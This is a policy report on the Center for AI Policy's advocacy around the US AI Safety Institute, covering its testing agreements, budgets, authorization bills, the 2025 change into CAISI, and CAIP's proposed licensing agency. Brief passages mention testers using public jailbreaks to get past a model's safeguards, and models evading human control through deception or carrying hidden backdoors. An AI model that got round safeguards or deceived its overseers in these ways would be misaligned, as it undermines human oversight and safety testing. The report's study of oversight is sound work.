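# The Center for AI Policy on the US AI Safety Institute and its 2025 change into CAISI

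## The institute and the advocacy group

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. The Department of Commerce opened it in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in June 2025 restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For most of that time, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, lobbied Congress for binding safety law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CAIP asked Congress to increase AISI's funding and establish it in law, but it also argued that voluntary standards would not restrain the AI companies.

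### A testing office inside a standards agency

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate anyone. Its staff have worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years, and companies use the results because they find them useful. For example, developers have voluntarily sent NIST their facial recognition algorithms since 2017, and NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and race, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Congress gave NIST a similar job for AI in a 2020 law. That law led to the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the House Science Committee (2026) describes as voluntary.

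On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties. Two days later, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST would establish AISI to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models." The institute was to help develop standards for testing models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments for researchers to study emerging risks. The announcement coincided with an AI safety summit in Britain, which was setting up its own institute. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). That month, the department also launched a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities,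 think tanks and advocacy groups to work with the institute on guidelines and measurement.

Congress took no part in any of this. NIST already had general powers under older statutes, which the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists, and presumably the department saw no need for a new law to open an office doing NIST's usual kind of work. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) bases its legal case on the fact that the department could also change AISI's scope or abolish it on its own, because AISI came out of an "agency-level administrative change."

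President Trump revoked the executive order behind AISI in January 2025. AISI continued for some months afterward, so its existence did not depend on the order alone, but in March 2025 Brookings still described it as established "on a temporary basis." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced the institute's new name and mission, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and Congress did not vote on the change.

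### How the institute tested models

AISI had no right to access developers' models without their agreement. On August 29, 2024, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into how to measure and reduce risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements."

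In 2024, AISI published two pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. The first, published on November 19, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings, the testers examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The upgraded model was more capable in all areas. Using publicly available "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), the researchers obtained answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

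The second evaluation covered OpenAI's o1, which did better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others. The tests took place before OpenAI released the full model on December 5, but the institute did not publish its findings until December 18, so people outside the company and the government could not read them before the release.

The other half of AISI's work was written guidance. On January 15, 2025, NIST published a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models," general-purpose models that could also help an attacker, and took public comments until mid-March. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the American approach to standards as light-touch, in contrast to the European Union, where such standards feed into regulation.

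### The October 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 24, 2024) gave AISI its most detailed instructions. It made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. AISI was to lead unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy," roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy and classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency. Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security purposes had to judge its fitness themselves.

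Several of the tasks had deadlines. Within 180 days, which meant by late April 2025, AISI was to:

- pursue preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before their release, checking whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the building of other models that could;
- issue guidance for developers on testing for such risks and managing them;
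- develop or recommend benchmarks for general ability in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

The institute had to report to the president within 270 days, and every year after that, on what its assessments had found, whether any model had needed fixes, and whether the testing methods were good enough. The first report would have been due in late July 2025, after the office's name and mission had changed.

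CAIP's article of November 7, 2024, lists the first task as "Test at least two frontier AI models within 180 days of the memo." The actual duty was weaker, because AISI only had to "pursue" voluntary tests, "subject to private sector cooperation." If every developer had declined, the institute could arguably have met its obligation by asking. CAIP's omission of this condition is odd, since it supports the group's wider argument about voluntary oversight better than almost anything else in the document. The condition made no difference in the short run, because AISI already had agreements with two companies and published results on a model from each within eight weeks of the memorandum.

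Under the memorandum, if AISI found that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, it was also to share that finding with the developer, along with any recommendations for reducing the risk. It could not block or delay a release, fine anyone, or compel a company to hand over a model, and there was no federal AI regulator to which it could refer the case. Agencies could apply their existing powers to AI products, but the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI. The closest the government had come to compulsion was a provision of Biden's 2023 order, based on the Defense Production Act, that required developers to share test results with it. That provision ended when Trump revoked the order.

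IAPS counts the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the first safety institutes, in Britain and Japan as well as the US. Brookings favored this design, calling a voluntary testing institution the best way to give companies the right financial incentives, because customers want reliable products and developers would come to the government's experts to show that theirs qualify. The argument is plausible for developers who already test their models and want credit for it, but much less convincing for a developer in a hurry, the kind CAIP built its program around.

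### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP launched in June 2023, some months before AISI existed. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, recalled in a spring 2025 fundraising appeal that the founding team was four volunteers with no political experience. An introductory post from the Center for AI Policy names Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Much of the volunteer team left soon after the first professional hires that winter. By April 2024 Green-Lowe was speaking as executive director in the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the April 2024 US-UK AI Safety Agreement* (2024), which welcomed a testing pact between the two governments. Green-Lowe came to the job from law, and the Center for AI Policy's staff biography, *Jason Green-Lowe*, mentions over a decade of product safety litigation and compliance work for nonprofits.

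The Center for AI Policy never had more than ten full-time employees. It says on its website that most of its funding came from individual donors, some of whom made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, and that it received seed money from an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. It took no money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. It did not disclose the individual donors' names, so outsiders could not fully verify its independence.

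The same page calls CAIP a "nonpartisan research organization," but "advocacy organization," the phrase in the introductory post, fits better. CAIP's 501(c)(4) tax status allowed it to campaign openly for particular bills and candidates, and by spring 2025 Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and 14 research papers.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which summarized its mission on its home page as "require safe AI," focused on catastrophic risks. Green-Lowe said the group worried most about biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, and "gradual disempowerment," a slow loss of human control over society. CAIP believed most AI models add little to these risks, so it wanted narrow laws that covered only the most advanced general-purpose systems and chips. In 2023 it described its goal as a "stop button for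 AI," a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware and shut down development in a clear emergency. By 2025 its model legislation instead called for mandatory private audits, backed by a small government office that could block a release.

Green-Lowe's appeal counted the work of NIST and AISI among "voluntary standards that companies would be free to ignore," and argued that a single company that ignored them would be enough to release something recklessly unsafe. CAIP supported bills to fund NIST's work on such standards, but Green-Lowe acknowledged that they took up only some of the group's time and that other organizations were better placed to push them. AISI was therefore never CAIP's main cause. CAIP concentrated on Congress because a new president can cancel an executive order at once, while Congress rarely repeals its own laws. AISI had the same weakness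 as an executive order, because the Commerce Department could reorganize it at will.

### Authorization and appropriation

CAIP's requests to Congress involve two kinds of law. An authorization establishes an office or program and sets out its duties. It may set a spending ceiling, but it provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. Congress is supposed to pass the authorization first, but *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that this order comes from the internal rules of the House and Senate, not the Constitution. Congress often funds offices and programs that no current law authorizes.

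If Congress passed a law creating a testing center and authorizing up to $50 million a year for it, the center would have legal duties but no money until a spending law provided some. That spending law could provide $10 million or nothing. House bill 8516 of the 119th Congress, as the tracking site Bill Sponsor reproduces it, would similarly write CAISI into law, but "subject to the availability of appropriations."

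AISI was in the reverse position, with some money but no statute of its own. CAIP complained in a November 2024 article that AISI lacked "formal authorization by Congress", but said in the same paragraph that it had "only $10 million authorized" for fiscal year 2024. The second use of the term is technically wrong, because Congress had appropriated the $10 million without authorizing AISI.

The lack of an authorization did not make the institute's spending unlawful. Under House rules, a member can object to an unauthorized appropriation and have it struck from a bill, and an executive order alone does not count as authorization. But a broad statute can be enough, and NIST's general powers may well have covered AISI's work. In any case, an appropriation that becomes law "carries its own authorization," a phrase Saturno quotes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A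 statute would have given the institute duties that survived a year without money and that a commerce secretary could not cancel. Congress would still have had to vote separately every year to pay staff to carry them out.

### Timeline, November 2023 to June 2025

Most dates for the Center for AI Policy's statements come from its own list. The date of its call on Congress to authorize AISI comes from the article making that call, and the date of the revised model legislation comes from Green-Lowe's biography.

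| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1, 2023 | The Commerce Department announces AISI |
| February 2024 | Raimondo names AISI's leaders; the consortium starts work |
| April 3, 2024 | CAIP welcomes the US–UK agreement on AI safety |
| April 9, 2024 | CAIP publishes its model legislation |
| August 29, 2024 | AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum expands AISI's tasks |
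| November 7, 2024 | CAIP calls on Congress to authorize AISI |
| November 19, 2024 | AISI publishes its evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| November 20, 2024 | An international network of safety institutes meets in San Francisco |
| December 18, 2024 | AISI publishes its evaluation of o1 |
| January 2025 | NIST issues its second draft on misuse risk; Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| February 19, 2025 | CAIP responds to reports of mass layoffs at AISI |
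| April 29, 2025 | CAIP releases a revised version of its model legislation |
| June 2025 | Lutnick turns AISI into CAISI |

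## What CAIP said about the institute's budget

On March 11, 2024, the White House released President Biden's budget request for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. The next day, in the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), Green-Lowe praised a proposed $50 million for AISI, $37 million for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency to assess the potential for AI misuse, and $32 million for a government drive to hire AI specialists. But Green-Lowe thought the sums were too small, writing that the $65 million proposed for AI across the Commerce Department "pales in comparison" to the billions that investors were putting into developing AI.

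CAIP asked for "a level of investment commensurate with the scale of the challenge" but did not say how much would be enough. To convey that scale, it cited a warning of an "extinction-level threat" in a report for the State Department. Any budget looks small compared with extinction, so the argument supports asking for more but doesn't help a member of Congress choose between $50 million and $500 million.

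NIST requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to a letter that Public Knowledge (2025) and other groups later sent to Congress. CAIP's $50 million is most likely the same request, rounded up. More importantly, NIST wanted the money for its main research account, to pay for AI work that included AISI's, so CAIP probably overstated the institute's share by attributing the whole sum to it.

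CAIP also signed an April 2024 letter urging Congress to grant the request in full. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of five organizations that led the effort, lists more than 80 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that CAIP wanted Congress to regulate supported more funding for NIST, presumably because its standards would not bind them. The letter is good evidence that few in the industry openly opposed AISI's budget, but it does not show how much support the rest of CAIP's program had.

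Congress did not provide the $47.7 million CAIP had asked for. For fiscal year 2024, it had allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on AISI but had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent. In March 2025, it extended that arrangement to the end of September instead of passing a new budget. CAIP and 23 other signatories, this time including Anthropic, asked again for the $47.7 million in May 2025. They had to reuse the old figure because NIST had not yet submitted a budget for 2026, and President Trump's outline had only one line about the agency, which did not mention AI.

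### The comparison with other countries

Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, argued at a House Science Committee session on AI bills in September 2024 that the US was underfunding its institute. The Center for AI Policy supported her argument in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024), which compared funding in the US, UK, EU, Canada and Singapore. The US total, at most $10 million, was "the least funding so far."

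CAIP took the totals from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank now known as CFG, and converted them into dollars. It worked out yearly sums by combining the think tank's information with British and Singaporean government sources. The EU had not said how long its initial budget would last, so CAIP assumed five years.

CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* gives the original amounts, so readers can redo the calculation. The table uses rough 2024 exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and $0.74 to the Canadian dollar.

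| Institute | Announced total | In US dollars | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £100 million | $130 million | About six years, to 2030 | $22 million |
| EU | €46.5 million | $51 million | Five years (CAIP's assumption) | $10 million |
| US | $10 million | $10 million | One year | $10 million |
| Canada | C$50 million | $37 million | Five years | $7 million |
| Singapore | S$50 million | $37 million | Unclear | $7 million if five years |

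Britain's announced total was 13 times the American one, but its yearly figure was only a little over twice as large. On a yearly basis, the US was roughly level with the EU and ahead of Canada. CAIP's "least funding" claim is correct for announced totals, but those totals cover one year of American funding and five or six years of other countries' funding. CAIP acknowledged this in its next sentence, calling the annualized American figure "middling at best." On a yearly basis, the phrase "far less than peers" in the article's title fits only the comparison with Britain.

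CFG describes the British £100 million as secure until 2030 in its summary table, but in the text it calls the sum an initial investment and says the government had also committed to maintain the institute's 2024/25 yearly funding until 2030. If the first £100 million covered two years, for example, Britain was spending about $65 million a year, more than six times the American amount. Spreading the sum out to 2030 would then badly understate the gap, which could help CAIP's argument.

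The American figure is ambiguous too. CAIP described it as the maximum for "FY24/25," which could mean $10 million across both fiscal years, an average of $5 million a year. That would put the US last on either measure. But the 2025 coalition letter says NIST could use up to $10 million annually, so $10 million a year is the better reading. Because this was a maximum, NIST was free to spend less.

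Multi-year totals reflect how long an institute can count on its funding, which yearly sums leave out. Canada's institute had little money but knew roughly what it would have until 2029, whereas AISI depended on a new vote every year. An institute that can't promise researchers a job beyond the current fiscal year will find it harder to hire them than one with the same annual budget and longer-term funding.

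CAIP also compared the institute's budget with private investment. Using figures from Stanford University's AI Index, it argued that the US invests far more in AI than any other country with a safety institute, so its spending on safety "doesn't match its investment in advancement." I expect a testing office's workload to depend on how many frontier models companies release and how hard they are to test, and much private investment goes into data centers and ordinary products that AISI would never examine. The British institute also tests American models, though Britain has no comparable AI industry. The ratio is fair evidence that the US government could afford to spend more, but a poor guide to how much more the institute needed. The same is true of CAIP's remark that the former football player Tom Brady earned nearly four times AISI's budget in a year as a Fox broadcaster.

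### Why CAIP thought the shortfall mattered

CAIP gave two practical reasons for caring about the budget. One concerned the case for regulation. Opponents of mandatory testing often say that it is too early because nobody yet knows how to test AI models reliably. Improving testing methods was part of AISI's job, and CAIP argued that the institute was unlikely to succeed "without sufficient resources and planning." Congress could keep citing unreliable tests as a reason to wait while declining to fund the work needed to improve them.

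This was more pressing because OpenAI and Anthropic had just agreed to let AISI test their models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had proposed a rule on reporting the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave). The rule would draw on AISI's guidelines.

I find this argument about the institute's budget persuasive, but it depends on a lack of government money being what holds the science back. Companies, universities and other governments also develop tests. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has since estimated the federal institute's costs, says that industry already excels at testing general capabilities and that much research on hidden backdoors could happen outside government. A federal office has a clearer advantage where testing requires classified information or weapons expertise. Even there, a member of Congress who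 opposes regulation for other reasons could accept that the tests had improved and still vote against regulation.

CAIP's other reason was that an underfunded institute would weaken American influence over international standards. CFG also thought funding gaps might affect the institutes' relative influence. It reported that some AI companies said in conversation that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. If Britain's larger budget buys expertise, and that expertise attracts companies, Britain could gain more say over how everyone tests. But the US has other sources of influence, above all that most leading developers are American. AISI, with its $10 million budget, hosted the international network's first meeting in San Francisco.

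### Budgets and output

The best objection to the comparison is that a budget measures what goes into an institute and is little guide to what comes out. The institutes also had different jobs, and the totals for two of CAIP's four peers paid for something quite different from AISI. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, in addition to evaluating models and helping to write codes of practice, and took its initial budget from existing funds. Singapore's center received its grant in 2022, before the other institutes existed, and CFG did not know how much was left.

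Early results support the objection. The EU AI Office had a larger announced funding total than AISI, but CFG found that it still had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. AISI hired the researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety within 74 days of announcing its leadership. The British institute had the most money and moved fastest, but CFG attributed its speed to political support and a flexible, startup-like structure as well as funding. Five institutes, most of them less than a year old, are too few to separate these causes.

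Money looks more important when we compare the same institute with and without a bigger budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* forecasts that CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 if Congress gave it an extra $16 million, and four if it did not. By 2029, the forecast is twelve reports with the extra money and five without it. NIST has an obvious reason to make these forecasts look good, since it is asking for the money, and the number of reports doesn't measure their quality. Still, the money would pay for 34 new positions, most of them for scientists and engineers, so it would very likely increase CAISI's output.

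So CAIP's ranking of countries is not a valid measure of how seriously each one took AI safety, but the objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that AISI could have done more testing with more money.

Even that claim is complicated by the same document, which shows that NIST had $51 million for AI in fiscal year 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, leaving about a quarter for later. NIST planned to commit about $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover NIST's whole AI program, and 2025 was a year of turmoil over federal staffing, so they don't show that CAISI had money to spare. They do suggest that NIST also needed people and stability to use its appropriation. CAIP argued in 2025 that cutting the institute's staff would save little.

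### Appropriations since 2024

A new spending law for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-74, was enacted on January 23, 2026, according to LegiList's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*. The amount for CAISI comes from the joint explanatory statement, in which the appropriations committees direct agencies how to divide their money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI. After two years of coalition letters, the institute's $10 million limit was the same as in 2024, when it was AISI.

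NIST's total budget rose from $1.157 billion to $1.847 billion. But *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), shows that nearly all of the increase went to projects that members of Congress had requested. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million.

IFP's cost estimate, from 2026, supplies what CAIP's statements lacked, a figure that starts from the work. Its researchers listed the tasks that the Trump administration had given CAISI, estimated the staff for each, and added computing, contracts and overhead. They consulted evaluation organizations and compared their numbers with staffing at the British institute. A limited center, able to run basic tests and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. One equipped for all of its tasks would cost $84 million:

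- $24.6 million for developing tests and standards
- $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring AI progress
- $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries
- $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government
- about $32 million for leadership, support staff, computing, contracts and other overhead

By comparison, IFP put CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year. That includes the $10 million appropriation and $5 million a year from a $10 million federal technology fund loan, which CAISI is spreading over two years.

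IFP's $84 million estimate is uncertain. In its summary, IFP says CAISI needs "at least" that much, but in its appendix it says "up to" that much. The estimate also assumes a flat cost of about $350,000 per employee, which IFP admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The task list includes work that CAIP never emphasized, such as tracking foreign AI development for the intelligence agencies. Even so, the estimate supports CAIP's view that the $50 million Biden requested was only a start. IFP also calculates that CAISI would need $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure is much weaker, because testing a model does not cost more for a larger government.

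IFP suggests that NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI from the agency's main research account without waiting for Congress. The 2026 law may make this harder. According to Federal Budget IQ, it restricts agencies from reallocating resources, and they need the appropriations committees' approval to do so for programs listed in the accompanying report.

For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus the $16 million increase. Gates and Szakal put the total at $28 million, apparently because they measured the increase from the 2026 appropriation, before an adjustment for inflation. The request would nearly triple CAISI's regular budget and roughly match IFP's limited version, but it is little more than half the amount CAIP considered inadequate in 2024. About $5 million of the increase is for research and published evaluations "promoting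 frontier AI that protects free speech and American values," a purpose CAIP had not argued for. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by more than half.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, not including CAIP, asked the House in April to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the 2026 level. The House spending bill would instead cut funding for NIST's research programs, excluding local projects, to $725 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate is $119 million below 2026. CAISI could still get an increase, but NIST would have to take the money from a smaller account. A separate House bill, which cleared committee in June according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), would authorize funding for CAISI but not provide it.

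The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* found that the Senate kept most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. Negotiators had not settled the final amounts when the foundation published its analysis on November 19. The temporary law funding the government expires on December 11, 2026.

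## A basis in law, and why CAIP wanted more than that

In an article of November 7, 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) noted that the Commerce Department could narrow or close AISI as easily as it had opened it. A larger budget would not have changed that. Meanwhile, the government was relying on AISI for more work, including tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the tasks in Biden's October memorandum. CAIP therefore argued that Congress should write the institute's responsibilities into law "to provide stability."

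The claim about the department's power is hard to dispute, but the conclusion needs qualifying because a statute protects only what it specifies. A law can require AISI to exist and to test models, but department leaders who dislike the work can still appoint an uninterested director, leave posts empty or choose undemanding tests. The main benefit of a law is that it makes neglect easier to see. For example, if it required two published evaluations a year, Congress would at least notice if none appeared.

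CAIP published its article two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. It did not mention the election and called authorization "a bipartisan issue," although a change of president was the most obvious reason to expect the "simple department-level action" CAIP warned about.

### Who signed the joint call

CAIP wrote that "top AI developers and a variety of industry and policy organizations" were making the same demand. It was almost certainly referring to the letter that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sent to the party leaders of both chambers of Congress on October 21 (ITI and ARI, 2024).

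CAIP's description of the signatories is accurate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, though Elon Musk's xAI did not. CAIP was one of the 66 signatories. About two thirds of them were companies or trade associations, including Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation.

The signatories asked Congress to merge the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act with the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act and pass the result before the end of 2024. Two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led the House bill. The signatories argued that a law would make NIST's role certain, and that without an institute of its own the US risked "letting other countries write the rules."

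In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called authorization the most important AI policy lawmakers could pass that year and described AISI's work as "voluntary standards and testing." ITI's president, Jason Oxman, stressed innovation and adoption. As with the budget letters, signing did not commit a company to the rest of CAIP's program.

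### Was CAIP consistent?

CAIP began commenting on the Senate bill on April 18, 2024, the day Maria Cantwell introduced it with Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee at the time. Over the next fifteen weeks, CAIP published three reactions to the bill that are hard to reconcile.

In its *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy said it was "thrilled" by the bill's plans for testbeds on biological, cyber and nuclear threats, and by the prospect of government and companies evaluating advanced models together. But it objected that the bill relied "exclusively on voluntary standards," which some companies would be tempted to ignore to get risky products to market first.

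Twelve days later, CAIP was much harsher in its memo *US Senate Gets Ready to Pile More AI Responsibilities on NIST* (2024), which covered the bill and a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King. CAIP called the two documents "a step forward for AI safety" but complained that neither created a dedicated regulator. Both would instead give NIST more responsibilities, which CAIP called "counterproductive" because NIST was committed to voluntary standards and did not want to regulate.

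On July 31, the Commerce Committee approved the bill along with three others, and CAIP no longer raised its objection. In the Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), Green-Lowe said the package "implements necessary safeguards without hindering innovation." By November, CAIP was asking Congress to put AISI's duties at NIST into law, although in April it had called roughly the same step counterproductive.

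CAIP never dropped its demand for a regulator. It published model legislation to create one nine days before the Senate bill appeared, and a revised version a year later. Its July statement and November 7 article did not mention the weakness of voluntary standards, so its later position could be read as a change of mind. But the July package it praised for its "safeguards" also included a bill that would have required companies to certify the transparency, accountability and security of their highest-impact AI applications, so this praise did not mean CAIP accepted voluntary standards as enough.

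Most of the record fits better with a two-step position, in which CAIP wanted to establish the testing office first and then add binding rules. The April 18 statement includes both steps, and in July Green-Lowe called the four bills "an excellent way to get started." Green-Lowe also said in July that committee passage was "just the beginning," but this is weaker evidence because the next sentence urged the full Senate to act, so Green-Lowe probably meant that a floor vote should come next.

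The word "counterproductive" still doesn't fit, because a supporter of two steps would normally call the first one insufficient, not harmful. The most charitable explanation is that CAIP feared that once NIST had the job, members of Congress might feel they had dealt with AI safety, and NIST would not want to become an enforcer. That is a serious worry, because a two-step plan fails if the first step uses up the political will for the second. By November, Biden's memorandum had given AISI many of the duties anyway, and leaving them out of statute would only have made them easier to cancel. CAIP did not give this explanation in its November 7 article, however, and it may simply have decided that a bill with a real chance of passing was worth backing.

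CAIP put the two demands together again on November 26, after the international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told the meeting, "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory." He said that nothing otherwise verified whether companies were following their responsible scaling plans, which are their own promises about the safeguards they will add as models become more capable. CAIP agreed, adding that the requirements would need some flexibility because the technology was changing fast. It also asked Congress and the incoming Trump administration to keep supporting AISI.

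Amodei was a useful witness for CAIP, since Anthropic would have to obey the rule. But a company that already tests its models loses little from a testing requirement and may gain if the requirement slows its rivals. CAIP also wanted more than mandatory testing. A developer could run every required test, find something alarming and release the model anyway, unless someone had the power to stop it.

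### The Frontier AI Administration

CAIP's model legislation would have created that power. The first version, announced in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, which would regulate potentially dangerous systems and have emergency powers against imminent threats. The bill also provided for civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection, and monitoring of AI hardware.

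The revised version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, shortened the agency's name to the Frontier AI Administration and gave private auditors a central role. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training or built only narrow AI with limited applications. Every other developer would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were enough to prevent catastrophic outcomes. The Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy the system.

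The bill would also set security standards for AI data centers, including checks on who their customers are. It would define a standard of care for lawsuits over damage caused by AI and establish procedures for government intervention in an emergency, with compensation for innocent parties.

The $1 billion threshold is easy to understand and would exempt almost every company in the country, but spending is only a proxy for danger. If training becomes cheaper, a later developer could build an equally capable model for less and need no permit, unless Congress or the agency lowered the figure. The audits could also be unreliable if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in financial auditing, because an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Government review of each audit would reduce that risk, but only if the agency had enough experts to spot a bad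 one.

The bill would have set up a team of government experts to track AI developments and inform federal agencies, which is close to part of what AISI was already doing. Those experts might have come from AISI, but CAIP mentioned neither NIST nor AISI in its announcement or on its summary page, *Model Legislation* (2025). An obvious division of labor would be for AISI to develop the tests, private auditors to run them, and the new agency to decide on permits. This would fit CAIP's April 2024 view that NIST was the wrong place for a regulator, and it would give an authorized AISI a clear purpose. But CAIP did not set out such an arrangement in either document, so it remained unclear how its two demands fit together.

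### Comments on the misuse guidance

CAIP meanwhile tried to improve the voluntary standards it considered inadequate by commenting on both drafts of NIST AI 800-1, AISI's guidelines on misuse.

In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the first draft for its risk thresholds, whistleblowing provisions and safe harbors. CAIP asked AISI to clarify who each document was for and when developers should carry out each practice, and suggested refinements to the practices themselves. The second draft, from January 2025, contained more detail on timing, and CAIP noted that several changes matched its earlier feedback. In the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), published on March 19, it proposed five further changes:

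- recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it;
- clarify which documents companies should share beyond their public transparency reports;
- encourage companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith;
- extend incident reporting to security incidents as well as confirmed misuse;
- add an appendix with examples of more and less open ways to deploy a model.

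The first change probably matters most, because a company that measures first can set its limit just above the result. A company that has already committed to a limit must either add safeguards or explain why it changed it. All the changes would have improved the document, but companies could still have ignored it.

CAIP's larger request, in both comments, was for guidance on misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, and excludes accidental harm to public safety. CAIP accepted that scope as appropriate but wanted a companion document on misalignment.

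The draft gives CAIP's request some support. It takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's 2023 order, which lists three examples of dangerous ability: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. AISI wrote appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on evading control. So the guidelines could cover a model because it might evade human control, but they contain little advice for its developer if that happens without a malicious user.

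### The case against authorization

Opponents of AI regulation had reason to resist even a voluntary office, because guidance can become binding rules, as the export-control bureau's proposed reporting rule suggested. CAIP, one of the groups asking for a modest testing office, also wanted a federal agency that could refuse permits, which made the fear more reasonable. The best reply is that Congress would have to approve any licensing system separately, but that is less reassuring where agencies can use powers they already have.

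Another objection is that the science was too young for a permanent institution. AISI conceded in its second draft that the best practices for evaluating models and measuring misuse risk "remain in flux." Congress could avoid this problem by assigning the institute a subject to study without prescribing its methods. A skeptic could also say that Congress had no urgent need to act because AISI was already working without a statute. CAIP answered that AISI could continue that way only as long as the Commerce Department wanted it to.

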